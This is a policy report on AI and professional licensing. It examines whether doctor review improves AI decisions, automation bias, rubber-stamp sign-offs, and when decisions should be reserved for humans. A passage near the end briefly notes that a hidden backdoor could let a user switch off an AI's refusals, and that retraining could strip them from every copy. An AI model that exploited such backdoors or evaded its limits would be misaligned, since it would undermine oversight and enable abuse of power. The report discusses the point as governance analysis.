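The Model Law would require a licence to design buildings, as well as products and machines that may affect public safety. It exempts employees who work under a licensed engineer, as long as they do not make the final design decisions. Most states have an industrial exemption for manufacturers' engineers, which typically covers employees who design their employer's products. NSPE reports that 53 states and territories have some kind of licensing exemption, and that the vast majority of engineers in industry and manufacturing are not encouraged to become licensed.

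The main argument for the exemption is that the public has other protection. A carmaker can test hundreds of prototypes, which nobody can do with a bridge, and it answers to safety regulators and must pay for injuries its products cause. Product teams also work across many states, and each state issues its own licences. The public affairs sector of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers supported the exemption but said it would reconsider if the licensing boards made it much easier to use a licence in other states (ASME, 2014).

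NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) recommends abolishing the exemptions, so that any engineer in responsible charge of work affecting public safety would need a licence. A gas disaster in Massachusetts in September 2018 is one of the better arguments for this. A gas company replaced old pipes without accounting for the pressure sensors on them, and high-pressure gas flowed into homes. The explosions and fires killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. State law exempted the utility from having a licensed engineer approve the plans, and none had done so. Massachusetts ended that exemption for gas work within months. However, one accident cannot show how often a seal would prevent such errors, and NSPE accepts that a licence does not guarantee safety.

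Because of the exemption, the same AI design tool can fall under different rules. An engineer who uses it to design a public footbridge must direct the work and seal the result, while one who uses it to design a factory robot may only have to satisfy the employer. Licensed engineers must also notify their client or employer, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules them and endangers the public, whereas unlicensed engineers have no such duty to a licensing board.

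### Software developers and AI autonomy

Software engineering has almost no licensing. NCEES introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, had opposed licensing around 2000 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. NSPE now wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The developers of the beam software currently need no licence, although the engineer who seals its results must have one.

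Without a licensing rule, developers and their employers decide for themselves how much to leave to AI. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft what role they wanted AI to play over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They emailed the survey to 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses, and kept 448 after removing those that were incomplete, careless or uninformative.

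Three AI models then sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks onto a five-level scale, using fixed rules and a majority vote. Each answer's level represented the most autonomy that the developer would accept. Two researchers independently coded the answers of 67 participants, and their results closely matched the models'.

| Level | What AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
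| 2 | Suggests | Decides and does the work |
| 3 | Produces the work | Must approve it before it takes effect |
| 4 | Decides and acts | May veto |
| 5 | Decides and acts | Little or nothing |

The median answer was level 3, and 74 per cent of answers were at that level or below. In the other 26 per cent, developers would let AI act without their approval, so the decisions would be automated. Developers kept more control over design and planning, and over work with people, such as mentoring, where the median was level 2. They gave AI the most freedom in testing and security checks, though many still wanted to approve code reviews themselves.

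Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it", which is similar to the idea behind the seal, although no board could punish this developer for a careless approval. Accountability did not reliably predict whether developers would give up the final decision. They were more likely to do so when a task was mentally demanding, and less likely when they saw it as part of their professional identity. Developers with more AI experience or a higher tolerance for risk were also more willing to give up the final decision, but years of experience in software made no clear difference.

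These are stated preferences at one company that is enthusiastic about AI, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The effects of accountability, identity and demand were small, and developers differed a great deal for reasons the survey did not capture. Level 3 requires a developer's approval before the work takes effect, but the developer can give it without having directed the work, whereas an engineer who approved a bridge that way would be plan stamping.

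## Whether review by a professional improves an AI decision

Many of the rules on AI in medicine, law, education and engineering assume that its work becomes more reliable when a professional checks it. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenged that assumption for medicine in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They predict that AI working alone will do some medical tasks better than a doctor who supervises AI. Emanuel, a bioethicist, had proposed with two colleagues in May that such autonomous AI should need a licence.

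Two of the four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a commercial interest in the answer. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Vinod, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI and that Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online. Vinod has also invested in Curai, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

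### The argument for leaving the doctor out

The essay has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already matches or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing several chronic diseases.
2. Its lead will grow, because the models keep improving while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, adding a doctor to correct it makes the results worse.
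4. AI will therefore probably be ready to do "some, maybe many" of these tasks alone by 2030, and keeping a doctor in the loop will then tend to harm patients.

Most of the evidence that AI already outperforms doctors comes from simulations. In one study, Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients, took part in 159 simulated consultations. Physician judges rated it favourably 97 per cent of the time on drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50 per cent for doctors. But everyone communicated by typed chat, which suits a language model better than a doctor. A small randomised trial from 2023 tested a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses for real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under usual care.

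The claim that supervision makes things worse relies mainly on older research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Combining humans and AI improved results when humans alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Those AI systems are long obsolete, though people's habits in using advice have probably changed less. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. This result is weaker because it suggests that the doctor's review is useless, not harmful.

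Emanuel's explanation, in an interview with Southwick, is that when AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. According to the essay, people also tend to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

### The replies

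John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, disputes that the tasks in the first premise amount to medicine. In Owens's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asked, "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" and answered that it is not. His argument may be a good reason to keep doctors, but it is a weak reason to have them check AI. A hospital could accept it, let AI make the diagnosis alone, and have a doctor discuss the diagnosis with the patient.

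Whyte also criticized the evidence for the first premise. He told Wired that some of the cited studies were simulations and that others contradicted the paper's conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI may perform the tasks well but questions whether patients benefit. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he points out that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps in care, sometimes without making anyone healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that doing a task better need not improve results for patients. Because it tested clinicians who had help from AI,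 it cannot show how AI would do alone.

Neither Whyte nor Ranji directly disputes the third premise, that a doctor's involvement makes a superior AI perform worse. Robert Wachter, a doctor who has written a book on AI in medicine, partly accepts it. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts without a doctor's help.

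Wachter's evidence is an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through written medical scenarios. The AI models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that these people were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that a patient with the worst headache of their life would say so. That criticism is fair, but real patients also leave things out because they don't know what matters.

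Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a study of 461 real online visits. AI questioned the patients by chat and recommended treatment, and doctors could see its recommendations before making their own. Judges rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the judges knew which recommendations came from AI, that the company behind the software sponsored the study, and that the AI made no recommendation in 21 per cent of cases because its confidence was too low. The doctors may also not have read the AI's advice, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when they review it.

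### What the comparisons leave out

The best-known recent comparison is Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The system starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

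| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would usually bring in specialists for a difficult case. Even alone, they scored 14 points higher when they looked things up, which suggests that comparing AI with doctors who are not allowed to consult anything exaggerates its lead.

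Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study of real patients' records in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of emergency cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out that the model had only text, while a doctor also uses images, sounds and the patient's manner. The person who wrote the notes had already chosen which of those signs to record. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a less favourable study, which found that models were good at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the other conditions that could explain the symptoms. Models have improved since that study, but the weakness matters because doctors use the list to decide what to rule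 out.

Besides bedside signs, simulated cases leave out missed follow-up appointments and harm from treatment. They also come from journals, which publish unusual cases with known answers, whereas many people who see a family doctor have nothing seriously wrong and need someone to recognise this without ordering unnecessary tests. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently, which should answer some of these objections.

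However, even that study will compare AI with doctors, not AI alone with AI whose answers a doctor has reviewed. A system can be twice as accurate as the average doctor and still benefit from review, provided the doctor recognises enough of its mistakes and leaves its correct answers alone.

### When review reduces errors

Three numbers determine whether review helps. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the AI gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils by changing them. After review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

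error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if this is less than *e*, which simplifies to:

ed > (1 − e)f

Review improves an AI's decisions only if the reviewer fixes more of them than they spoil. Suppose a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 3 per cent of its correct answers. The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions as the AI improves, with small differences due to rounding.

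| AI's errors | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 50 | 25 | 29 | 54 |
| 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |

A doctor who catches half of an AI's errors but changes 3 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones cuts a 10 per cent error rate to 7.7 per cent but raises a 2 per cent rate to 3.9 per cent. Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors the doctor catches and f is the share of correct answers the doctor makes wrong. For this doctor, that threshold is about 5.7 per cent. For Emanuel's AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who catches half the errors would have to make fewer than one in 2,000 correct answers wrong to reduce the error rate.

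So the third premise can be true, but it does not follow from AI being better than doctors. It depends on *d* and *f*, which vary with the task. A lawyer who looks up a citation in a legal database will almost always find the case if it exists, so *f* is close to zero and the check is worthwhile even if the AI rarely invents cases. The same is true of an engineer who recalculates the load on a beam. But a reviewer who diagnoses a vague pain or marks an essay is substituting their own judgement for the AI's, and will sometimes replace a better one.

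The formula also gives all errors equal weight. At an AI error rate of 2 per cent, the doctor in the table introduces about three errors for each one corrected. Review would still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were on average more than three times as harmful as the introduced ones, for instance if the doctor stopped overdoses and occasionally replaced a good drug with one that works slightly less well.

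A clinic could also have doctors review only the decisions the AI marks as uncertain. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and marks 100 decisions as uncertain, including 12 of the errors. If a doctor reviews only those 100, they correct six errors and spoil about three correct answers, leaving about 17 errors, compared with 39 if they reviewed all 1,000. This works only if the AI's errors are concentrated among the decisions it marks as uncertain, and doctors would not see the errors it leaves unmarked.

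### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias lowers *d*, because a reviewer who trusts the AI too much lets its errors through. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group's scores on those cases were around 23 points lower. This happened even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

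The effect was smaller in a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

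Accurate AI makes its reviewers less watchful. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to blame a doctor who trusted an AI that had been right the last 20 times. If an AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a run of 20 answers has about a two-in-three chance of containing no errors. Reviewers therefore get little practice at spotting mistakes, and their experience suggests that looking for them is a waste of time.

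Lost skill may lower *d* further. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share in which experienced doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795) before the introduction to 22.4 per cent (of 648) afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI in the later period was about 25 per cent, still below the original rate without it, which makes a change in patients or workload more plausible. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the whole decline, but it is a good reason to run a trial.

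Algorithm aversion, by contrast, raises *f*, because a doctor who distrusts good advice will replace correct answers with wrong ones. Some doctors may also overrule AI because they value their independence. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a national survey of 2,708 physicians, 65.8 per cent said they valued their own autonomy above an AI model's clinical efficacy.

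The *JAMA* argument holds only if doctors remain averse to AI. If they come to trust it as it improves, they will overrule it less often, and both *d* and *f* will fall towards zero. The error rate after review will then approach the AI's own, so review will neither reduce errors nor add to them. This seems more likely in a busy clinic than doctors continuing to overrule a system that is nearly always right. Review would still be a poor use of doctors' time, and they would take the blame for errors they had no real chance of catching.

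Practice may help reviewers somewhat. In some studies, AI alone beat doctors using the same AI, but *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that many participants had never used such advanced tools before. With experience, users might learn which answers to question, although a new version of the model could make that knowledge out of date.

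### How sign-off decays

The refusals at the insurer Cigna show that a doctor can sign a decision with very little review when the volume is high. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 30 doctors full time for the two months. ProPublica also reported that one medical director had refused about 60,000 claims in a single month. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to refuse 50 claims.

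In terms of the formula, these doctors could hardly have corrected any wrong decisions or spoiled any right ones, so the error rate after review was the same as the software's. Cigna's system was also much simpler than modern AI, which suggests that doctors can stop checking software even when the technology isn't impressive.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. The policies also make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, because a human is supposedly there to catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

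Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan before the agency used the algorithm. One objection is that a tool better than existing practice could sit unused while the agency runs trials. Utah's officials made a similar complaint about comparing software with an ideal clinic. But the trials need not be long if the agency tests the reviewers as well as the software from the start.

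Unlike many of the officials Green had in mind, professionals can lose their licence. Cigna's doctors faced that risk too, but it is a weak deterrent if the licensing board never sees how long a doctor spent on a case.

### What would make review real

A reviewer needs enough time for each case, and the employer usually decides how much they get. Software already records when someone opens a file and when they approve it, so an employer or regulator could easily look for approvals that were too fast for anyone to have read the file. Limiting the number of cases per shift and investigating reviewers whose typical times are implausibly short would be more useful than setting a minimum time per case. Some cases take ten seconds and others an hour, and a doctor could meet the minimum by leaving a file open without reading it.

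Reviewers also need the evidence behind the AI's answer. A doctor who sees only an AI summary cannot notice that it omits an allergy, and an engineer who checks only the arithmetic cannot notice that the calculation uses the wrong span. The reviewer should be able to open the original scan, test results or drawings, and to question the patient or client where that matters. This tends to conflict with the software's purpose, which is often to save the professional from reading all that material.

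Reviewers who form a view before seeing the AI's answer are more independent, but they do not necessarily make fewer errors. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. In the formula, that raises both *d* and *f*. The method therefore suits tasks in which the AI makes a fair number of mistakes, and could do harm where the AI makes very few. It also takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so a hospital might reserve it for a random sample of cases and for the most dangerous decisions.

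Finally, an employer should measure how often reviewers overrule the AI and how often they are right to do so. The override rate alone is ambiguous, since a rate of zero could mean that the AI made no mistakes or that reviewers did not check its decisions. With an AI error rate of 2 per cent, the doctor in the earlier example would overrule about 4 per cent of decisions, and three-quarters of those overrides would be wrong, even though the override rate might suggest healthy scepticism.

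Airport X-ray software inserts fake images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. A hospital could likewise plant known errors among the AI's drafts, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a patient, and use the results to estimate *d*. If a reviewer caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 50 per cent, give or take about 14 points. To estimate *f*, independent experts could judge a sample of the reviewer's overrides without knowing which answer came from the AI. For a prescription, they could also check later what happened to the patient.

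These measurements would sometimes show that the reviewer was making decisions worse. The employer could then require a second professional to confirm each override, which should reduce *f*, or limit review to the cases where the AI is least reliable. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that two doctors, Parsons and Rodman, would want a clinician to answer for the treatment however accurate AI becomes. Their claim is about responsibility, so a lower error rate would not refute it.

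## Sorting decisions into reserved, supported and automated

If an AI makes fewer mistakes than professionals at some task, and their review of its output adds more errors than it removes, a rule that reserves the decision for professionals will lead to more wrong diagnoses or wrong marks. A professional body could still defend the rule, but it would need a reason other than accuracy. Legal scholars and philosophers have proposed several such reasons while debating whether people have a right to a human decision.

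### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known version of the right to a human decision. American versions are narrower. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's highest court that a computer-generated risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. In 2022 the White House proposed letting people opt out of automated systems "where appropriate", but the proposal had no legal force.

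Huq finds that none of the main arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision." He cites Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment and found far fewer. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity, and would rather give people other ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

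Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that flaws in human judgement do not by themselves justify replacing it, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

A professional body can reserve a decision for humans without settling this dispute. According to Shany (2023), campaigners for new human rights have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Reserving a single decision requires much less, so an argument that fails to establish a general right may still justify reserving prison sentencing for humans.

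### Someone who answers for the decision

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) argues that a judge commits to a ruling and can be asked to defend it, and that an AI cannot commit itself to a decision in this way. Litigants may value this commitment even when they think the ruling is wrong. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more errors.

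Tasioulas accepts that the people who design an AI and choose to use it can answer for it, and that this is important, but he thinks answering for a system in general differs from answering to one person for one decision. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas criticises, values a judge's sense of responsibility only as a means to sound and affordable results.

Volokh's view works well for most of medicine and engineering. A patient harmed by a wrong dose mainly needs treatment and compensation, and an insured company can probably pay more reliably than a doctor who never saw the request. But a criminal court also condemns what the defendant did, and it is reasonable to want that judgment to come from someone who has heard the case and will defend the verdict. This argument supports reserving for humans any decisions that judge a person's conduct, but only if the human actually makes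 them, unlike Cigna's doctors, who were only nominally accountable for their refusals.

### Reasons and a hearing

In Plato's *Laws*, doctors who treat free citizens question the patient, explain the illness and get consent before prescribing, while those who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing. Tasioulas compares machine learning to the slaves' doctors. His deeper worry is that an AI could give a good legal justification that played no part in its decision. He cites an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, likewise argues that an AI could predict a good judge's ruling from patterns of syntax in legal texts.

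A human signature does not solve this problem, because the person who signs may never have held the reasons the claimant receives. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, discusses Nevada's plan for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If a referee disagreed with a draft, the agency would investigate the discrepancy, which would give a busy referee a reason to agree.

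But human officials often give no reasons either. Huq points out that the US Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, and Cox (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that human judges do not give the kind of explanation critics demand of machines. Huq adds that being judged by a hurried stranger, who may simply dislike you, can be more humiliating than an impersonal decision.

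The case for a hearing is stronger. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq objects that a right to human review of refusals would help others besides people like her. Applicants with more money or education are more likely to appeal, some will lie, and reviewers will reverse some correct refusals, giving benefits to the wrong people. He also notes that when the law uses fixed criteria, such as an income limit, an applicant's special circumstances may be irrelevant.

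That last point does not cover Taylor, who complained that the information was wrong. She needed someone with the power to correct it, but software could still make the first decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the procedures that American courts already require of government. A challenge after the decision is enough if the delay does little harm, but a pupil facing expulsion or a defendant facing prison must have a hearing first.

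### Decisions that belong to an office

Some acts count only when a person with the right authority performs them. For example, a court clerk who correctly predicts a sentence has not sentenced anyone. Legislators could give software that authority, though, so anyone who argues for reserving these acts to people has to show why legislators should not.

Stephen Henderson and Kiel Brennan-Marquez base their answer on role-reversibility, the idea that a human judge, unlike an AI, could one day stand trial under the same law. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that role-reversibility serves further aims, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other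 means.

Huq regards mercy as a poor basis for a right, since nobody is entitled to it, but a legislature could still want judges to be able to show it. The more serious problem is that judges who are free to be merciful are also free to be harsh. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

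This argument covers punishment and a few similar uses of public power, such as expulsion from a state school. It hardly applies to sizing a beam or reading a scan. Where it does apply, the legislature should decide whether software may hold the office, and a school should not decide this itself by buying an automated disciplinary system.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. A specialist's examination can supply one for a retinal scan, but no later examination will show that a burglar deserved three years rather than two. Measuring how often an AI agrees with judges shows only how well it imitates them. Cox argues that building a machine judge usually means fixing its objectives in advance, which, when people dispute those objectives, weakens the claim that its decisions are better. Even Huq accepts that leaving some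 of the law's aims open lets the law adapt, and that human decisions can help with this.

Inconsistency in human judgement also harms people. Tasioulas discusses work by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on "noise", or unwanted variation in judgements. Some judges are harsher than others, and the same judge may decide differently after their football team loses, neither of which benefits defendants. Modern AI also doesn't need an objective written out as a formula. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that current systems can work with vague legal concepts.

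If one model decides every case, its makers' reading of a vague standard becomes the only one. When two judges read a standard differently, an appeal court can see the disagreement and resolve it. This is a good reason to reserve decisions for professionals when the standard is disputed, but it no longer applies once people agree on a standard. Examiners can agree on a marking scheme for a chemistry question much more easily than on what makes an essay original.

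### People who can refuse

A human who receives an improper order may refuse it. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. AI could remove this check by doing their work. The same can happen on a small scale in a school, where a head teacher who wants to expel weak pupils to improve results needs staff to go along with it. Huq notes that automation also makes a power cheaper to use, so an institution may use it more often.

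The best objection is that developers can build AI to refuse improper orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan fear "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever controls them, without fear of punishment. They want the US government to prove that its AI agents will refuse unlawful orders before it uses them in high-stakes work. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even if Anthropic asks. Such a system might well refuse more often than a tired employee who needs the job.

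*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* essay, contains the counterargument that society allows conscientious objection only for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. This matters less for professional refusal, which rests on the profession's standards, not on anyone's conscience. Control of the AI is a bigger problem. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a hidden backdoor could let a user switch off an AI's limits. Whoever can retrain the model could also remove its refusals from every copy at once, whereas an employer has to persuade or replace staff one at a time. The case for leaving a decision to humans is therefore strongest when the organisation that would gain from an abuse also controls the AI.

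### Five questions for a professional body

Haupt writes that the extent of possible harm should determine how strictly a state licenses an activity. A professional body could apply the same principle to single decisions by asking five questions:

- **Can the error be undone?** If it can, a complaint or an audit afterwards may be enough.
- **Can someone check the result cheaply?** A cheap, reliable check catches errors without handing the whole decision back to a human.
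- **Does the decision take something away from someone?** If so, that person has a claim to a hearing, and the power is open to abuse.
- **Do people agree on the standard?** If they don't, nobody can show that the AI is more accurate.
- **Who pays if the decision is wrong?** An organisation that saves money by automating while others bear the errors has little reason to fix them.

A rule should reserve a decision for a professional if it takes something important from a person under a disputed standard, or if errors would be both irreversible and hard to detect. An organisation may automate a decision if errors are easy to find and correct, people agree on the standard, and the organisation bears the consequences of its mistakes. All other decisions should be supported, which means that a professional makes them for now, but an employer with good evidence could automate them later without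 a change in the law.

The table applies these questions to twelve decisions, assuming that the AI is at least as accurate as the professionals wherever accuracy is measurable. The placements are this report's analysis, not the policy of any professional body.

| Decision | Can the error be undone? | Cheap check? | Takes something away? | Agreed standard? | Who pays for errors? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
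| **Medicine:** renew a stable patient's blood pressure tablets | Usually, if caught early | Yes, with recent tests | No | Yes | Patient; developer, if liable | Automated, if tests are recent and the developer is liable |
| **Medicine:** refuse insurance cover as medically unnecessary | Not if delay does harm | No | Yes | Often disputed | Patient | Reserved |
| **Medicine:** end life support | No | No | Yes | No | Patient | Reserved |
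| **Law:** issue a claim for a small unpaid invoice | Usually | Yes, against the invoice | Not before judgment | Yes | Law firm, if insured | Automated, with sample checks |
| **Law:** advise a client to settle | Yes, until the client signs | No | No | No | Client | Supported |
| **Law:** pass a prison sentence | No | No | Yes | No | Defendant | Reserved |
| **Teaching:** mark short science answers in a national exam | Yes, by re-marking | Yes | Sometimes a grade | Yes | Exam board, if re-marks are free | Automated, with free human re-marks |
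| **Teaching:** mark essays in a national exam | Partly | No | Sometimes a university place | Partly | Student | Reserved |
| **Teaching:** expel a pupil | Rarely in full | No | Yes | No | Pupil | Reserved |
| **Engineering:** choose a floor beam once an engineer has confirmed the span and loads | Yes, before construction | Yes | No | Yes | Engineering firm | Automated, with a separate calculation |
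| **Engineering:** approve a public bridge | Not after a collapse | No | No, but it puts the public at risk | Mostly | Public | Reserved |
| **Engineering:** close a gas valve when the pressure is too high | Yes | Yes | Gas supply, briefly | Yes | Gas company | Automated |

Renewing prescriptions and marking short exam answers are the clearest examples of decisions that usually require a human now but perhaps should not. Utah is testing an exception for renewals, but Ofqual's ban on using AI as the sole marker applies even to a one-line answer about photosynthesis. In both cases the professional mostly applies an agreed standard to a few facts. Designing a beam is similar, but an engineer would still have to direct and seal the whole design.

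An insurer, for example, could manipulate the questions by claiming that refusing a treatment takes nothing away because the patient never had it. The body should therefore compare the outcome with what the person already had or was entitled to. By that test, refusing to renew the blood pressure tablets takes something away, so the software should pass doubtful requests to a doctor rather than refuse them. Like the one-way rules on insurance refusals, this would not prevent wrong approvals.

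### Where there is no doctor

Suppose a remote district has 1,000 patients with a dangerous but treatable illness, and one doctor who can see 100 of them. In this invented example, 10 per cent of untreated patients suffer serious harm, compared with 3 per cent of those the doctor treats and 2 per cent of those an AI treats alone. If the law reserves treatment for the doctor, 93 patients suffer serious harm, 3 of them treated by the doctor and 90 untreated. If the AI treats everyone, 20 do. Requiring the doctor to approve each of the AI's decisions would again leave most patients waiting.

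The five questions seem to give the wrong answer here. The decision looks like one to reserve because a missed diagnosis may be irreversible and hard to detect, but leaving 900 people untreated is irreversible too. The questions about whether errors can be undone or checked are meant to limit harm, so good evidence that the AI does less harm than whatever patients would otherwise get should override them. That evidence has to come from similar patients, because a system that did well in a Boston hospital might do badly where the nearest laboratory is a day's drive away.

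One objection is that poor patients would be treated by AI while rich patients kept their doctors. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege", where most people get automated approximations and the well-off get human service. Yet forbidding the AI would not give the district a second doctor. The objection is stronger as a warning that a government might stop training doctors for places where software seems good enough. Permission to use the AI could therefore depend on continued funding for human care, and patients should be able to see the doctor when the AI's confidence is low. If the AI is safer, rich patients will want it too. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, suggests that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision.

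Courts are also short of people. Tasioulas cites estimates of 30 million backlogged cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. In a debt dispute, an AI ruling that both sides accept may be better than a ten-year wait. A shortage of judges does not justify letting software send people to prison, because the argument for a human judge in those cases does not depend on judges making fewer mistakes than software. The state can instead hire more judges or release defendants while they wait.

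### A review date and a way to end the reservation

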